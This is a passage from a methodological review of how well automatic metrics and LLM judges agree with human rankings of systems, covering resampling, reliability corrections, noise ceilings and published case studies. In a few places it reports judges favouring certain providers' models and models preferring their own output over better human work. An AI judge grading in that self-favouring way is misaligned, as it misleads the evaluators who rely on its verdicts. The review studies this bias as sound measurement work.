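| Texts | The same systems on new texts of the same kind |
| Systems | New systems of the same kind on the same texts |
| Systems and texts | New systems on new texts |
| Raters | The same systems and texts with other raters from the same pool |

When resampling texts, the evaluator uses the same draw of texts for both the metric and the human scores, then recomputes the correlation. After perhaps 1,000 draws, the evaluator takes the middle 95 percent of the correlations as the interval.

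Resampling should keep related scores together. A strict rater is probably strict throughout, so a resample should include all of that rater's scores or none of them. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) likewise resamples whole recorded conversations, each with its ratings on all eight aspects. On seven of the eight, the interval for agreement between the judge and people overlapped the interval for agreement among people. One of the seven was the handling of accents, where both intervals included zero (−.12 to .17 and −.01 to .29), so the overlap there is not evidence that the judge is good.

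Resampling systems works badly when there are few of them. A resample of five systems contains only 3.4 different ones on average, and the duplicates tie with each other in both rankings. Leaving out one system at a time is more informative. In the running example, the tau of .60 between diversity and the human ranking becomes 1.00 without D, .67 without B or E, and .33 without A or C.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a rho of .92 with their ranking on 33 real changes, but the bootstrap interval extended down to .50. Rho stayed at .90 or above when any one model was left out, but fell to .73 when one of the four sources of real changes was left out. The real changes also barely separated the models (*p* = .07). The two rankings very probably agree, but how closely is much less certain than the .92 suggests.

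Scoring more texts narrows the confidence interval for a system-level correlation, and an automatic metric can do this with little extra effort. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found wide intervals when metrics scored only the summaries that people had judged. Using the metrics to score each system on the entire test set narrowed the intervals, even though the human scores stayed the same.

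### Weak systems add easy pairs

An evaluator can raise tau without improving the metric by adding systems that are obviously bad. For example, the fluency ranking has a tau of −.40 with the human ranking. If the evaluator adds the configuration that produces near-gibberish, it comes last on fluency, and readers would surely put it last too. This adds five concordant pairs to the original three, and tau becomes (8 − 7)/15 = .07. With five such configurations, which fluency and the readers put in the same order, tau is (38 − 7)/45 = .69 and its *p*-value is about .005, even though fluency still orders A to E as badly as before.

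An earlier analysis of 75 systems from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, ranked them once with an LLM judging which passages were relevant and once with people judging, and reported a tau of .89 between the two rankings. When Clarke and Dietz (2024) removed the bottom 15 systems in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tau fell to .84.

The bottom 15 systems raised tau slightly because the LLM and the people agreed on almost every pair that included one of them. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs and the top 60 form 1,770, so the bottom 15 contributed 1,005. The published taus imply that the LLM and the people disagreed on only about 10 to 20 of those 1,005 pairs, compared with about 140 of the other 1,770. Among the top 20 systems, tau was .51, so the LLM and the people disagreed on nearly a quarter of pairs. People had judged only 27 queries,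 as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, so some of the disagreement at the top may be noise in the human ranking.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) makes the same objection more generally. Competitions include dozens of systems of very different quality, but practitioners usually compare a few strong systems or small variants of one. A judge that cannot tell these apart can still have a high correlation across all the systems in a competition.

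The same problem affects small test sets. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether a few questions from a benchmark rank models in the same order as all of them. Their models' accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark ranged from 10 to 59 percent, and over such a wide range even a tiny selection of questions can have a high tau with the full ranking. But with ten questions, no selection method correctly ordered two models 2 points apart more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, ordered them correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

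Yauney and colleagues report the smallest difference in accuracy at which a small test ranks two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. By that standard, 25 questions from MMLU-Pro were too few for 51 percent of the comparisons among models with 8 billion parameters. Evaluators could do something similar with human rankings by reporting the share of concordant pairs separately for close and distant systems.

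### How many systems, and which ones

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of models affects measured agreement, using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. When they compared benchmarks on small random sets of models, the standard deviation of tau across sets approached .25. Tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, ranged from about .65 to .99 depending on how many models were compared.

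They also found that tau was lower among neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7, than among the same number of models drawn from the full range of quality. The gap was largest for small sets. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods. They also recommend reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. This is necessary because sampling from the whole range makes results more repeatable but also adds pairs that are easy to rank. Ten systems are enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but hardly enough to distinguish a tau of .70 from one of .80, a difference of about two pairs out of 45.

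They also advise against fixed thresholds for "high" agreement. Pearson's *r* was about .2 higher than tau for the same benchmarks, so a threshold of .8 is much stricter for tau. They instead compare a new benchmark's correlation with those of existing benchmarks, and count it as agreeing if it is no more than one standard deviation below their average. This rule is lenient, since about 84 percent of benchmarks would pass if the correlations were normally distributed, however low the average was. (Their Python package is called BenchBench, like the unrelated one that calculates Zhang and Hardt's measures.)

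### Reliability and the correction for noise

A low correlation can mean that two methods measure different things, or that one of them is too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs each method's reliability, which is how closely its scores on one sample match its scores on another.

The simplest estimate is split-half reliability. The evaluator divides the texts at random into two halves, computes each system's mean score on each half, and correlates the two sets of means, averaging over many random splits. Each half has only half of the data, so this correlation, *h*, is too low for the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

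*r* = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

If the halves correlate at .60, the reliability of the full set is 1.2/1.6 = .75.

The two halves must not overlap, because overlap inflates the correlation. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026), a study of subjective ratings, tested a common shortcut that draws half of the raters and apparently correlates their averages with those of the whole group. On SOMOS, a collection of rated speech clips, the shortcut gave a correlation of .72, while two separate groups of raters correlated at only .30.

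Noise widens the spread of each method's scores but does not make the two methods vary together, so it pulls their correlation towards zero. Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. With *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) for the two reliabilities,

corrected *ρ* = *ρ* / √[*r*(*a*) × *r*(*b*)]

Suppose a metric has a reliability of .95, human scores have a reliability of .75, and the two correlate at .55. The corrected correlation is .55/√(.95 × .75) = .65. Noise explains the difference between .55 and .65, and the remaining gap to 1 is real disagreement. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) applied the correction to methods of testing how persuasive models are. The average rho rose only from .25 to .29, so noise was not the main reason the methods disagreed.

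The formula assumes that the errors of the two methods are independent of each other and of the true scores. Using both methods to score the same texts can break this assumption, because a set of texts that is unusually easy for one system may raise both its metric score and its human score. The corrected correlation can then exceed 1. For example, an observed correlation of .80 with reliabilities of .50 and .90 becomes 1.19. The formula is meant for Pearson's *r*. It is a reasonable approximation for rho but doesn't apply to tau, because noise affects tau only if it changes the order of a pair.

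Low reliabilities make the correction very unstable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, split the people who had rated AI output for 237 occupations into halves. The occupations' average ratings in the two halves correlated at .049, with an interval from .010 to .087. This gives a reliability of .093, but anything from .02 to .16 fits the interval. Even with a noise-free judge, the correction would multiply the observed correlation by between 2.5 and 7. The paper treats its estimate as context that depends on assumptions, not as a limit for every comparison of judges with people.

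A corrected correlation also estimates how well two rankings would agree if they were free of noise, which real rankings are not. It helps to show whether two methods measure the same quality, but an evaluator who has to act on a noisy ranking should look at the uncorrected value.

### The ceiling set by human noise

The same formula gives the highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach. A perfect metric would correlate with the human scores at the square root of their reliability, which is .87 if the reliability is .75. A metric can exceed this by luck, or if its errors resemble those of the raters, but not on average.

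In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) applied this argument to metrics for generated text. They define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgments. They pointed out that even a metric that measured true quality exactly would not agree perfectly with people, because people judge a limited number of texts.

They measured the effect on 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarization systems. They resampled the human judgments to estimate how often the human order of a pair would differ from the true one. On both datasets, a perfect metric would disagree with the human order on about 5 percent of pairs, giving a tau of about .90 instead of 1. A second human evaluation of the same size would disagree with the first on about 6.5 percent of the translation pairs.

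Subtracting this 5 percent from a metric's error would make the metric look better than it is. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations, disagreed with people on 10.2 percent of the translation pairs. Wei and Jia estimate that it would still be wrong on 8.6 percent with unlimited human judgments and unlimited texts. Human noise added only 0.3 points, because people were mostly uncertain about the same close pairs as the metric. A noisy human ranking therefore limits the best metrics much more than mediocre ones.

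The ceiling falls when the systems are close in quality. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from an annotator who always gives a text its true score. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in the 2019 translation competition were less than 3 points apart.

More ratings per text raise the ceiling, with diminishing returns. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives the formula for *n* ratings per item:

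ceiling = √[*V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*)]

where *V* is the variance of true quality between items and *E* is the average variance of single ratings of the same item. If the two are equal, the ceiling is .71 with one rating, .87 with three, .91 with five and .95 with ten. How many ratings are enough depends on the task. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected semantic ratings, estimates that a reliability of .90 would take about 14 raters per item when they judge items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they judge them in context.

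Cumlin's version of the ceiling allows the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement to vary from item to item. It takes the variance of the items' average ratings, subtracts their average squared standard error, divides by the original variance and takes the square root. With a variance of .50 and an average squared standard error of .10, the ceiling is √(.40/.50) = .89.

Cumlin used this method to examine a model that predicts how good speech recordings sound. Over 2,500 clips, the model's predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at .87, and the ceiling was .95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to .39 but the ceiling fell only to .70, so noisy ratings explain only part of the drop. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each, so the method suits single texts but can't be used for most rankings of systems.

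System rankings allow a more direct method, which also works for tau. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of questions ranked eight models in the same order as an established benchmark. They first drew equally small samples from the benchmark itself, ranked the models on each, and averaged the tau with the full ranking over 50 draws. This average is the agreement to expect from sample size alone, so only a tau below this average suggests that the new questions measure something else.

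Some papers use "human ceiling" to mean one person's agreement with the rest of the panel, which is usually much lower than the correlation a perfect scorer could reach. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of 140 speech samples. A single rater correlated with the consensus at .62, while the average of all 80 was reliable enough that a perfect scorer could reach .99. A metric that correlates at .65 on such data agrees with the panel better than a typical rater does but is still far below .99.

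### Reliable scores from the wrong raters

These calculations can't show whether the human scores measure the right quality. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels who had rated the same 1,600 summaries, 100 from each of 16 systems. The judge's correlation, averaged over four aspects, was .55 with the three experts and .04 with the five crowdworkers.

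The crowdworkers' average coherence ratings were slightly more reliable than the experts' (.83 against .79), so the crowdworkers were not simply careless. These reliabilities limit the judge's correlation to .91 with the crowdworkers and .89 with the experts. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the judge's correlation with the experts from .57 to .64 but leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at .03.

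The article being summarized explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, while the system that wrote the summary explained about 1 percent, no more than chance would give. The crowdworkers' agreement with one another therefore reflected something other than the quality of the systems. For the experts, the system explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation. Narayanan recommends checking how much of the variation the system explains before using a panel to rank systems.

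The reliabilities in that study come from comparing raters on the same summaries. Splitting the articles into two halves and correlating the 16 system means across them would probably have exposed the problem, since the crowdworkers' rankings of the systems on the two halves should barely correlate. To measure how reliable a ranking of systems is, an evaluator should therefore split the texts as well as the raters.

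## Measured agreement between automatic, LLM-judge and human rankings

In the running example, the three automatic metrics have taus of −.40, −.20 and .60 with the same human ranking. The agreement reported in published comparisons of real systems also varies widely, and much of that variation is within single studies.

### Five judges on the same comparisons

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five LLM judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between responses from nine systems. In each comparison, a user had voted for one of two responses. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and a system won only if the judge picked it both times. Otherwise the comparison counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and to each judge's verdicts, and compared the resulting rankings.

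Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, prompt, sample and analysis before they collected the verdicts. After seeing some of the results, they dropped a sixth judge because it would have needed another hosting account. Earlier work had suggested that LLM judges often disagree with people about single responses but still rank systems in much the same order, so Han and Kim predicted a median tau above .80, but the median was .67.

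| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Reversed pairs, of 36 | Extra score for Anthropic systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .302 | .889 | 2 | −.110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .266 | .889 | 2 | −.104 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .217 | .667 | 6 | +.072 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .202 | .667 | 6 | +.101 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .052 | .167 | 15 | +.245 |
| Majority of the five | .267 | .778 | 4 | |

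Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual comparisons, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column shows the judge's average score for Anthropic's systems minus the voters' average score for them, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

With nine systems, a tau of .56 is significant, so four of the five judges agreed with the voters more than chance would explain. Combining the judges did not help much. Their majority vote reversed four pairs, twice as many as either of the two best judges alone.

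With only nine systems, the rankings alone can't show why the judges differ. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same share of ties and the same rate of agreement with the votes as each real judge, but placed the disagreements at random. Each real judge's tau was within the range that covered 95 percent of its simulations, so even a tau of .167 could come from a judge that often disagrees with voters but has no bias toward particular systems.

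The scores by provider do show bias. Voters put three Claude models in the last three places. The three judges that rated Anthropic's systems higher than the voters did are the ones with the lowest taus, and the two that rated them lower have the highest. A judge that underrates the models at the bottom of the human ranking still leaves them at the bottom, so this kind of bias doesn't reduce its tau. The two taus of .889 may therefore be partly due to a bias that happened to match the votes.

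A shared provider does not fully explain the bias. Opus and Sonnet favored Anthropic's systems and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, marked them down, and Luna, from OpenAI, favored them most. Han and Kim suggest that Luna's poor result might be due to running with reasoning turned off, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because Haiku also ran without reasoning.

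The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheap Haiku and Flash-Lite did. This doesn't necessarily mean their verdicts were worse, because casual voters may reward presentation while a stronger model checks whether the answer is correct. Han and Kim had no independent measure of correctness to test this.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not have fixed the disagreements, because a judge with little noise settles quickly on its own answer, whether or not people share it. Voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to match that preference reliably on 22 of them, whereas the human votes needed 50 or more on 8 pairs. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet still failed to match it reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

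### Practitioners, counselors and other readers

Agreement was much weaker in *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), a study of marketing ideas. In the study, 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 comparisons between outputs from 16 models for 100 brands. The three tasks were to produce short insights about a brand or its customers, campaign ideas, and "wild" ideas. Three LLM judges then compared the same pairs under three judging prompts, which gives 27 correlations with the human rankings across the three tasks. Spearman's rho ranged from .04 to .63, with a median of .33. With 16 models, only five of the 27 correlations are statistically significant.

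Bhat and colleagues conclude that LLM judges cannot replace experts for this work. However, the human rankings were uncertain. Practitioners preferred the top model to the bottom one only about 61 percent of the time. Within a task, the gap between the highest and lowest Bradley-Terry scores rarely exceeded 0.3. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of about that size if all 16 models were equally good and the comparisons were spread evenly over the tasks.

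A judge could not have matched such rankings closely, however good its judgments. The ranking over all three tasks is more informative, since its gap of .45 is well above the roughly .18 that sampling error would produce. But Bhat and colleagues compared judges with people one task at a time. The wild ideas gave the highest correlations, around .6 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so at least that human ranking was not pure noise.

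The practitioners also had no written criteria and chose the response they preferred, while the judges followed prompts that rewarded, for example, surprise or a single clear idea. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this difference in instructions.

Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, found that AI assessors agreed with experts as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Eleven models wrote subject lines of up to six words for 23 German counseling emails, to help counselors quickly see what each client needed. Five counselors and four OpenAI models sorted the 253 subject lines into good, fair and poor, then ranked the lines within each group.

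| Pairs of assessors | Average tau | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two counselors | .54 | .48 to .66 |
| A counselor and an AI model | .54 | .47 to .61 |
| Two AI models | .68 | .62 to .71 |

These figures cover only 137 of the 253 subject lines. Agreement on the full set was too low by the study's own standard, so Steigerwald and Albrecht kept only the lines that at least six of the nine assessors had put in the same group. This means at least two counselors and one AI model agreed on every remaining line, so the filter raises the agreement between people and AI as well as the other figures. The comparison between the rows is more useful than the values, though the filter may have affected the rows differently.

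The emails were also fictional, written by experienced counselors because real ones are confidential. The taus measure the assessors' agreement about single subject lines, not whether they would put the eleven models in the same overall order.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), LLM judges and crowdworkers ranked six systems' summaries of each document. Tau between the judges' and the crowd's rankings, averaged over documents, ranged from .61 to .78, depending on the judge and the aspect. The judges matched the crowd's majority preference on 71.5 to 84.2 percent of pairs. These percentages are lower than the taus would imply if there were no ties, because tau was computed against the crowd's average ranking and the percentages against its majority vote on each pair.

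Human ratings sometimes vary too little for exact agreement to show whether a judge can rank. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the experts' median fluency rating was 5 out of 5 for 86 percent of 1,600 summaries. A judge that always gave a 5 would match the experts 86 percent of the time but could not rank anything. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched them on only 13 and 25 percent of summaries, mostly because they were stricter. Yet their unrounded scores had a tau-b of .25 and .30 with the expert ratings, so they did identify some of the differences the experts saw.

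### Judges that agree with one another

Without human ratings, an evaluator can check a judge only against other judges. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked models almost identically, with an average pairwise tau of .91 and Kendall's *W* of .98. The paper suggests that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, but judges with the same wrong preferences would also agree this closely.

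Han and Kim could test this because they had human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different providers, each reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Both were wrong about the same pair, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was wrong on seven. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions Luna shared with either of the other two judges, seven of the eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion.

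A second judge is therefore useful mainly for exposing a bad one. Without human votes, an evaluator could not tell which judge was wrong when two disagreed, and would not notice an error that both made.

Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 more recent comparisons. When all twelve chose the same response, the user had voted for it only 60.6 percent of the time. Part of this disagreement must be noise in the votes, since each comparison has one vote from one person. Noisy votes also affect Han and Kim's finding that their three cheaper judges all disagreed with the vote on 15.8 percent of comparisons, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. When a user picks the worse response, all good judges will disagree with the vote.

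Changing the judge does not always change the ranking. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, several judges differed in how strictly they marked but ranked 12 systems in the same order. Agreement with human graders was less certain. The main judge's scores correlated with the graders' average at rho = .76 on 30 solutions written by people and .49 on 15 written by language models. Ranking systems requires the judge to mark model-written work, but the samples are too small to establish that it marks such work less well.

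### Nine measures of persuasiveness

Automatic methods can also disagree when they are meant to measure the same quality. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published methods for measuring persuasiveness on the same fifteen language models. No accepted true ranking exists, so they tested only whether the methods agree with each other. Where a method needed a simulated person to persuade or an LLM judge, they used the same model in that role throughout.

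In one task, the model talks a simulated person into eating less meat. In others, it argues for a political opinion, rewrites a text to make it sound more convincing, plays a con artist asking for money, or writes misleading evidence for a false claim.

Seven models ranked first on at least one method, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two and last on another. The average rho between methods was .25 for the eight methods with reliable scores and .24 for all nine. The two methods that agreed most had a rho of .73. Correcting for noise barely raised the average, so the methods must differ in what they measure.

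Refusals explain some of the disagreement. The main analysis scores a refused attempt as zero, so a model that declines to manipulate is ranked as unpersuasive. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts, the average rho rose from .25 to .34. More than half of the rise came from excluding Claude Fable 5.1 from one task, where it refused every game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word.

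A model can also refuse without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined to write about the false claims, but 64 percent of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of defending it. Models that declined more often, openly or not, scored lower on this method, so the score mostly measured willingness to defend false claims. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that did support the claim, the method's average rho with the other reliable methods rose from −.26 to .38.

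General capability, by contrast, makes methods agree for a reason that has little to do with persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions. The ranking by political argument correlated more strongly with capability (rho = .90) than with any other persuasion method. After they removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, the average rho between methods fell from .25 to .15.

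Five of the reliable methods test open argument or harmless persuasion, and their rankings agreed moderately (average rho .56). The three that test manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (.03) or with the other five (.06). This split is plausible because some capable models refuse to manipulate, but it was one of eighteen groupings tested, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

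Agreement was also weakest among the frontier models, where it matters most. The average rho was .00 for the five frontier models, compared with .35 for the ten models that ran locally, most of them small. With only five models, any single rho is very coarse, but the result fits the pattern in earlier sections, where the weakest systems were the easiest to agree on.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

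In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about 56 capability and safety benchmarks, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the benchmarks measure what they are meant to, two in the same group should rank models more similarly than two from different groups. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

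Capability benchmarks passed only half of this test. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks, so the two labels may describe one general ability. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed weakly, and many correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were near zero or negative. A concept such as bias may cover several separate behaviors, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

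Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring method often predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than measuring the same concept did. When they divided scoring into three formats (multiple choice, free text checked for an exact match, and free text scored by an LLM judge), a shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM-judge scoring and everything else, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Benchmarks that used an LLM judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure.

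The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because benchmark developers choose a format to suit the task. But the bias benchmarks show the same pattern more directly. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on one benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias on two benchmarks.

Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, a bias benchmark, gives a model a short passage and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. For example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model could get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report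 when they release a model.

### A benchmark index and work graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score on a task as the share of items it meets on the checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Only a score of 100 percent would make handing over the task acceptable.

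In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the hand grading with 65 percent each. They were also close on the index, with Astra at 166 and Fable at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). However, they were not the index's top two that month, because Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, while Fable tied with Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable's score differs by two points between these reports, so a gap of that size means little.

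Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared the successors of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra a month later. The two new models led the index with roughly equal scores, but in hand grading GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

The index may still have ordered the two models correctly, but it didn't show a difference that mattered for this work. The hand grading is also a limited reference, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organization, and checklist items differ in difficulty. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and removing such tasks changes what the average measures.

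Using an LLM judge to make such grading cheaper would be risky. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### What LLM judges changed

Before LLM judges, most automatic metrics compared a text with a reference written by a person, at first by counting shared words and later by comparing a model's internal representations. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Colombo and coauthors, compared how such metrics ranked systems. Old and new metrics resembled one another much more than they resembled human ratings. Human ratings of one aspect also predicted human ratings of another better than all the automatic metrics combined. Adding more metrics of the same kind therefore revealed little more about what people thought.

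These metrics could still rank systems well in some settings. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore disagreed with people on 10.2 percent of pairs of translation systems, which corresponds to a tau of about .80. Three of the five LLM judges in Han and Kim's study had a lower tau. The comparison is unfair to the judges, because translation has reference texts and the translation competitions included systems of very different quality.

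The main advance of LLM judges is that they don't need a reference. A brand has no single correct campaign idea, so word overlap with a reference is almost useless, while a judge can at least compare two ideas. Evaluators can also tell a judge what to look for, but this makes the results depend on the instructions. In the marketing study, GPT-4o's rho with practitioners on brand insights was .17 under a prompt written by advertising strategists and .52 under one adapted from a general test of creative writing.

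LLM judges may also be ranking their own output or that of a closely related model, a problem that word-counting metrics did not have. The pattern that Colombo and coauthors found persists with LLM judges. The AI assessors in the counseling study agreed with one another more than with the counselors, and benchmarks scored by LLM judges form a separate group in Desai and colleagues' data.

### Why the results differ so much

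Two studies usually differ in their systems, texts, judges, readers and coefficients, so comparing their headline figures explains little. Differences within a study are better evidence, because most of these things stay fixed. Each row below gives the largest range that one change produced in the marketing study.

| What varied | Study | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Han and Kim | tau .17 | tau .89 |
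| Judge, for brand insights | Bhat and colleagues | rho .14 | rho .52 |
| Task, with the same judge and prompt | Bhat and colleagues | rho .24 | rho .63 |
| Judging prompt, with the same judge and task | Bhat and colleagues | rho .17 | rho .52 |
| Anchor model, with the same judge | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | tau .35 | tau .51 |
| Frontier or local models | Dementaviciute and colleagues | mean rho .00 | mean rho .35 |
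| Refusals scored as zero or excluded | Dementaviciute and colleagues | mean rho .25 | mean rho .34 |

The choice of judge produced the widest range, but that range depends heavily on Luna. Without Luna, the lowest tau in Han and Kim's study is .67. The marketing figures are also the extremes of many noisy correlations, so the true effects of the judge, task and prompt are probably smaller than they appear in the table.

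The row for anchors uses results for mostly strong models, with Qwen3 235B as the judge. The anchor that best reproduced the ranking from all pairwise comparisons had a tau of .45 with the human ranking. The anchor QwQ 32B reproduced the all-pairs ranking less well but had the highest tau with the human ranking, .51. A more complete set of comparisons shows the judge's preferences more accurately, but those may differ from people's preferences.

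Agreement probably varies between studies largely because some compare systems that are further apart than others. Practitioners could barely separate the 16 models in the marketing study, and the rankings of frontier models in the persuasion study showed no agreement. But this cannot explain the differences between judges in Han and Kim's table, since all five judges ranked the same nine systems on the same responses.

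Whether the methods assess the same thing matters at least as much. The summarization judges rated the same named aspects as the crowdworkers and agreed with them fairly well. The marketing judges and practitioners worked from different instructions, and the persuasion methods used different tasks under the same name. In those two studies, a low coefficient partly reflects real differences in what the methods measured.

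These influences are hard to predict for a new task, so Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits it. In their data, people's preferences were stable with 25 votes per pair of systems on 15 of the 23 pairs, and with 50 votes on another seven.

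## What a negative correlation can mean

A negative tau between a metric and a group of readers means that they put more pairs of systems in opposite orders than in the same order. The metric may give higher scores for something that readers dislike, but there are simpler causes, and an evaluator can check most of them without collecting new data. It makes sense to check the direction of the scales first, since that takes a minute, and what readers value last, since that may require new ratings.

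### A reversed scale

Lower is better for perplexity, error counts and failure rates, so these measures correlate negatively with human ratings when they give similar rankings. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on models' long-term memories, compares the failure rates of eight models with Elo scores from 150 ratings by six people. Pearson's *r* was −.90 for one kind of failure and −.88 for the other. According to the paper, the negative sign is expected because better models should have higher Elo scores and fewer failures.

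*Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of the feedback that models give to writers, used a diversity metric that counts repeated three-word runs, so a high value means low diversity. The metric had a correlation of *r* = −.55 with people's ratings of how specific the feedback was, which means that people tended to rate more varied feedback as more specific.

Ranks cause the same problem, because the best rank is the lowest number. In the running example, correlating the diversity scores with the column of human ranks gives a tau of −.60 instead of .60. Fluency gets .40 instead of −.40, so it looks like the better metric.

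Correcting the scale can also turn a positive correlation negative. Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *LingGen*, a paper on controlling the style of generated text, report perplexity and human fluency ratings for four methods:

| Method | Perplexity | Human fluency rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 12.0 | 3.73 |
| LingGen | 15.4 | 4.60 |
| PiLM | 17.7 | 3.80 |
| PTG | 21.5 | 4.20 |

Low perplexity is supposed to indicate fluent text, so the lowest perplexity should rank first. With that ordering, tau between the two columns is −.33. Tau on the raw values is .33, which looks like weak agreement.

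An evaluator can check for a reversed scale by converting every score so that higher is better, then trying the metric on two texts whose correct order is obvious. These could be a good paragraph and the same paragraph with its words shuffled for perplexity, or a good paragraph and one sentence repeated ten times for diversity.

Some papers report only absolute correlations, so their readers can't make this check. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports only absolute correlations between 72 metrics and human ratings of stories from ten systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so an absolute tau of .56 means that a metric ranked either 35 pairs or only 10 in the same order as people did. For single stories, the metric most strongly correlated with coherence was a count of repetition, at .38, but the table doesn't show whether people found repetitive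 stories more or less coherent.

In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) studied eight systems that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones and vice versa. They used the absolute values of correlations only for perplexity and a measure of distance between texts, because lower scores are better on both. Multiplying those scores by −1 would also have accounted for this, without hiding any real disagreement.

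### Too few systems

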